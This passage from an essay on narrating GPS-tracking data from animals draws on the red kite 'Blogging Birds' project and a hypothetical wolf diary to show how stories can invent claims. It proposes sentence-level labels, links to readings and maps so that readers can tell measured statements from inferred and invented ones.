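The roosting rule printed in *Blogging Birds* is a starker case, because it requires only a position in woodland at or after six in the evening. A dead kite under a tree meets that condition, and the RSPB had used the tags mainly to find dead birds. Detecting such an error takes evidence from outside the record. *A LEAP Forward in Wildlife Conservation* presents a framework for working out why GPS-tagged birds died and evaluates it using necropsies and site visits. Its data came from a project that tagged 1,251 red kites and recorded 423 deaths. Few makers of talking collars will check so thoroughly, but they could at least film some animals and compare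 the labels with the video.

### Keeping the text worth reading

Strict checking can leave very little of a narrative. In the account of the wolf's night, it leaves two riverbanks, a temperature, some hours of activity and a minimum distance. Readers of the kites' stories disliked bare accounts, so a developer who only deletes unsupported claims will probably lose readers.

A narrator can add interest honestly by comparing a night with the wolf's usual nights, or by adding maps and weather to the record. Questions help too. Most of the kites' posts ended with one, such as "Will Wyvis settle down here?", and several readers said it made them want to read on. A question asserts little, but it can take something for granted. "But what could she be looking for in heather?" presupposes that the kite was looking for something.

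The page layout can also help readers check the narration. *Blogging Birds* displayed each post over a map of the bird's positions, a simple form of separate panels for story and data. Readers can see the measurements without clicking anything, but they have to match each sentence to the map themselves, and the map is lost when someone copies the text. People also use data differently. Some of the students who wrote posts relied on the overall pattern on the map, some clicked on individual positions, and others preferred the table.

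Links from sentences to readings do the matching for the reader. They are cheap to add if a program wrote the text or code checked it, because the software can store the readings it used. In a wolf diary, they might work like this:

| Sentence | What tapping it shows |
|---|---|
| "At four I was on the west bank." | The 04:00 position on a map |
| "Perhaps I hunted." | About five hours of activity, with a note that the collar can't identify hunting |
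| "My pups were waiting." | "No reading. Added for the story." |

The note in the second row is essential because, without it, a link from "I hunted" to an activity graph would look like proof. Most people would never open the link to find out that the graph doesn't prove hunting.

A label written into the text stays with it. But one label for the whole diary doesn't show which sentences are invented, and studies of fiction give little reason to expect it to make readers more careful. Marking each sentence as measured, inferred or invented would be more useful, though it would detract somewhat from the story. I would combine sentence labels with links, and keep a small map beside the diary for readers who never tap anything.

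None of this helps with a collar or a tree that speaks aloud, because listeners have no page to look at. The sentence itself has to name the source, as in "My collar lost me for three and a half hours."
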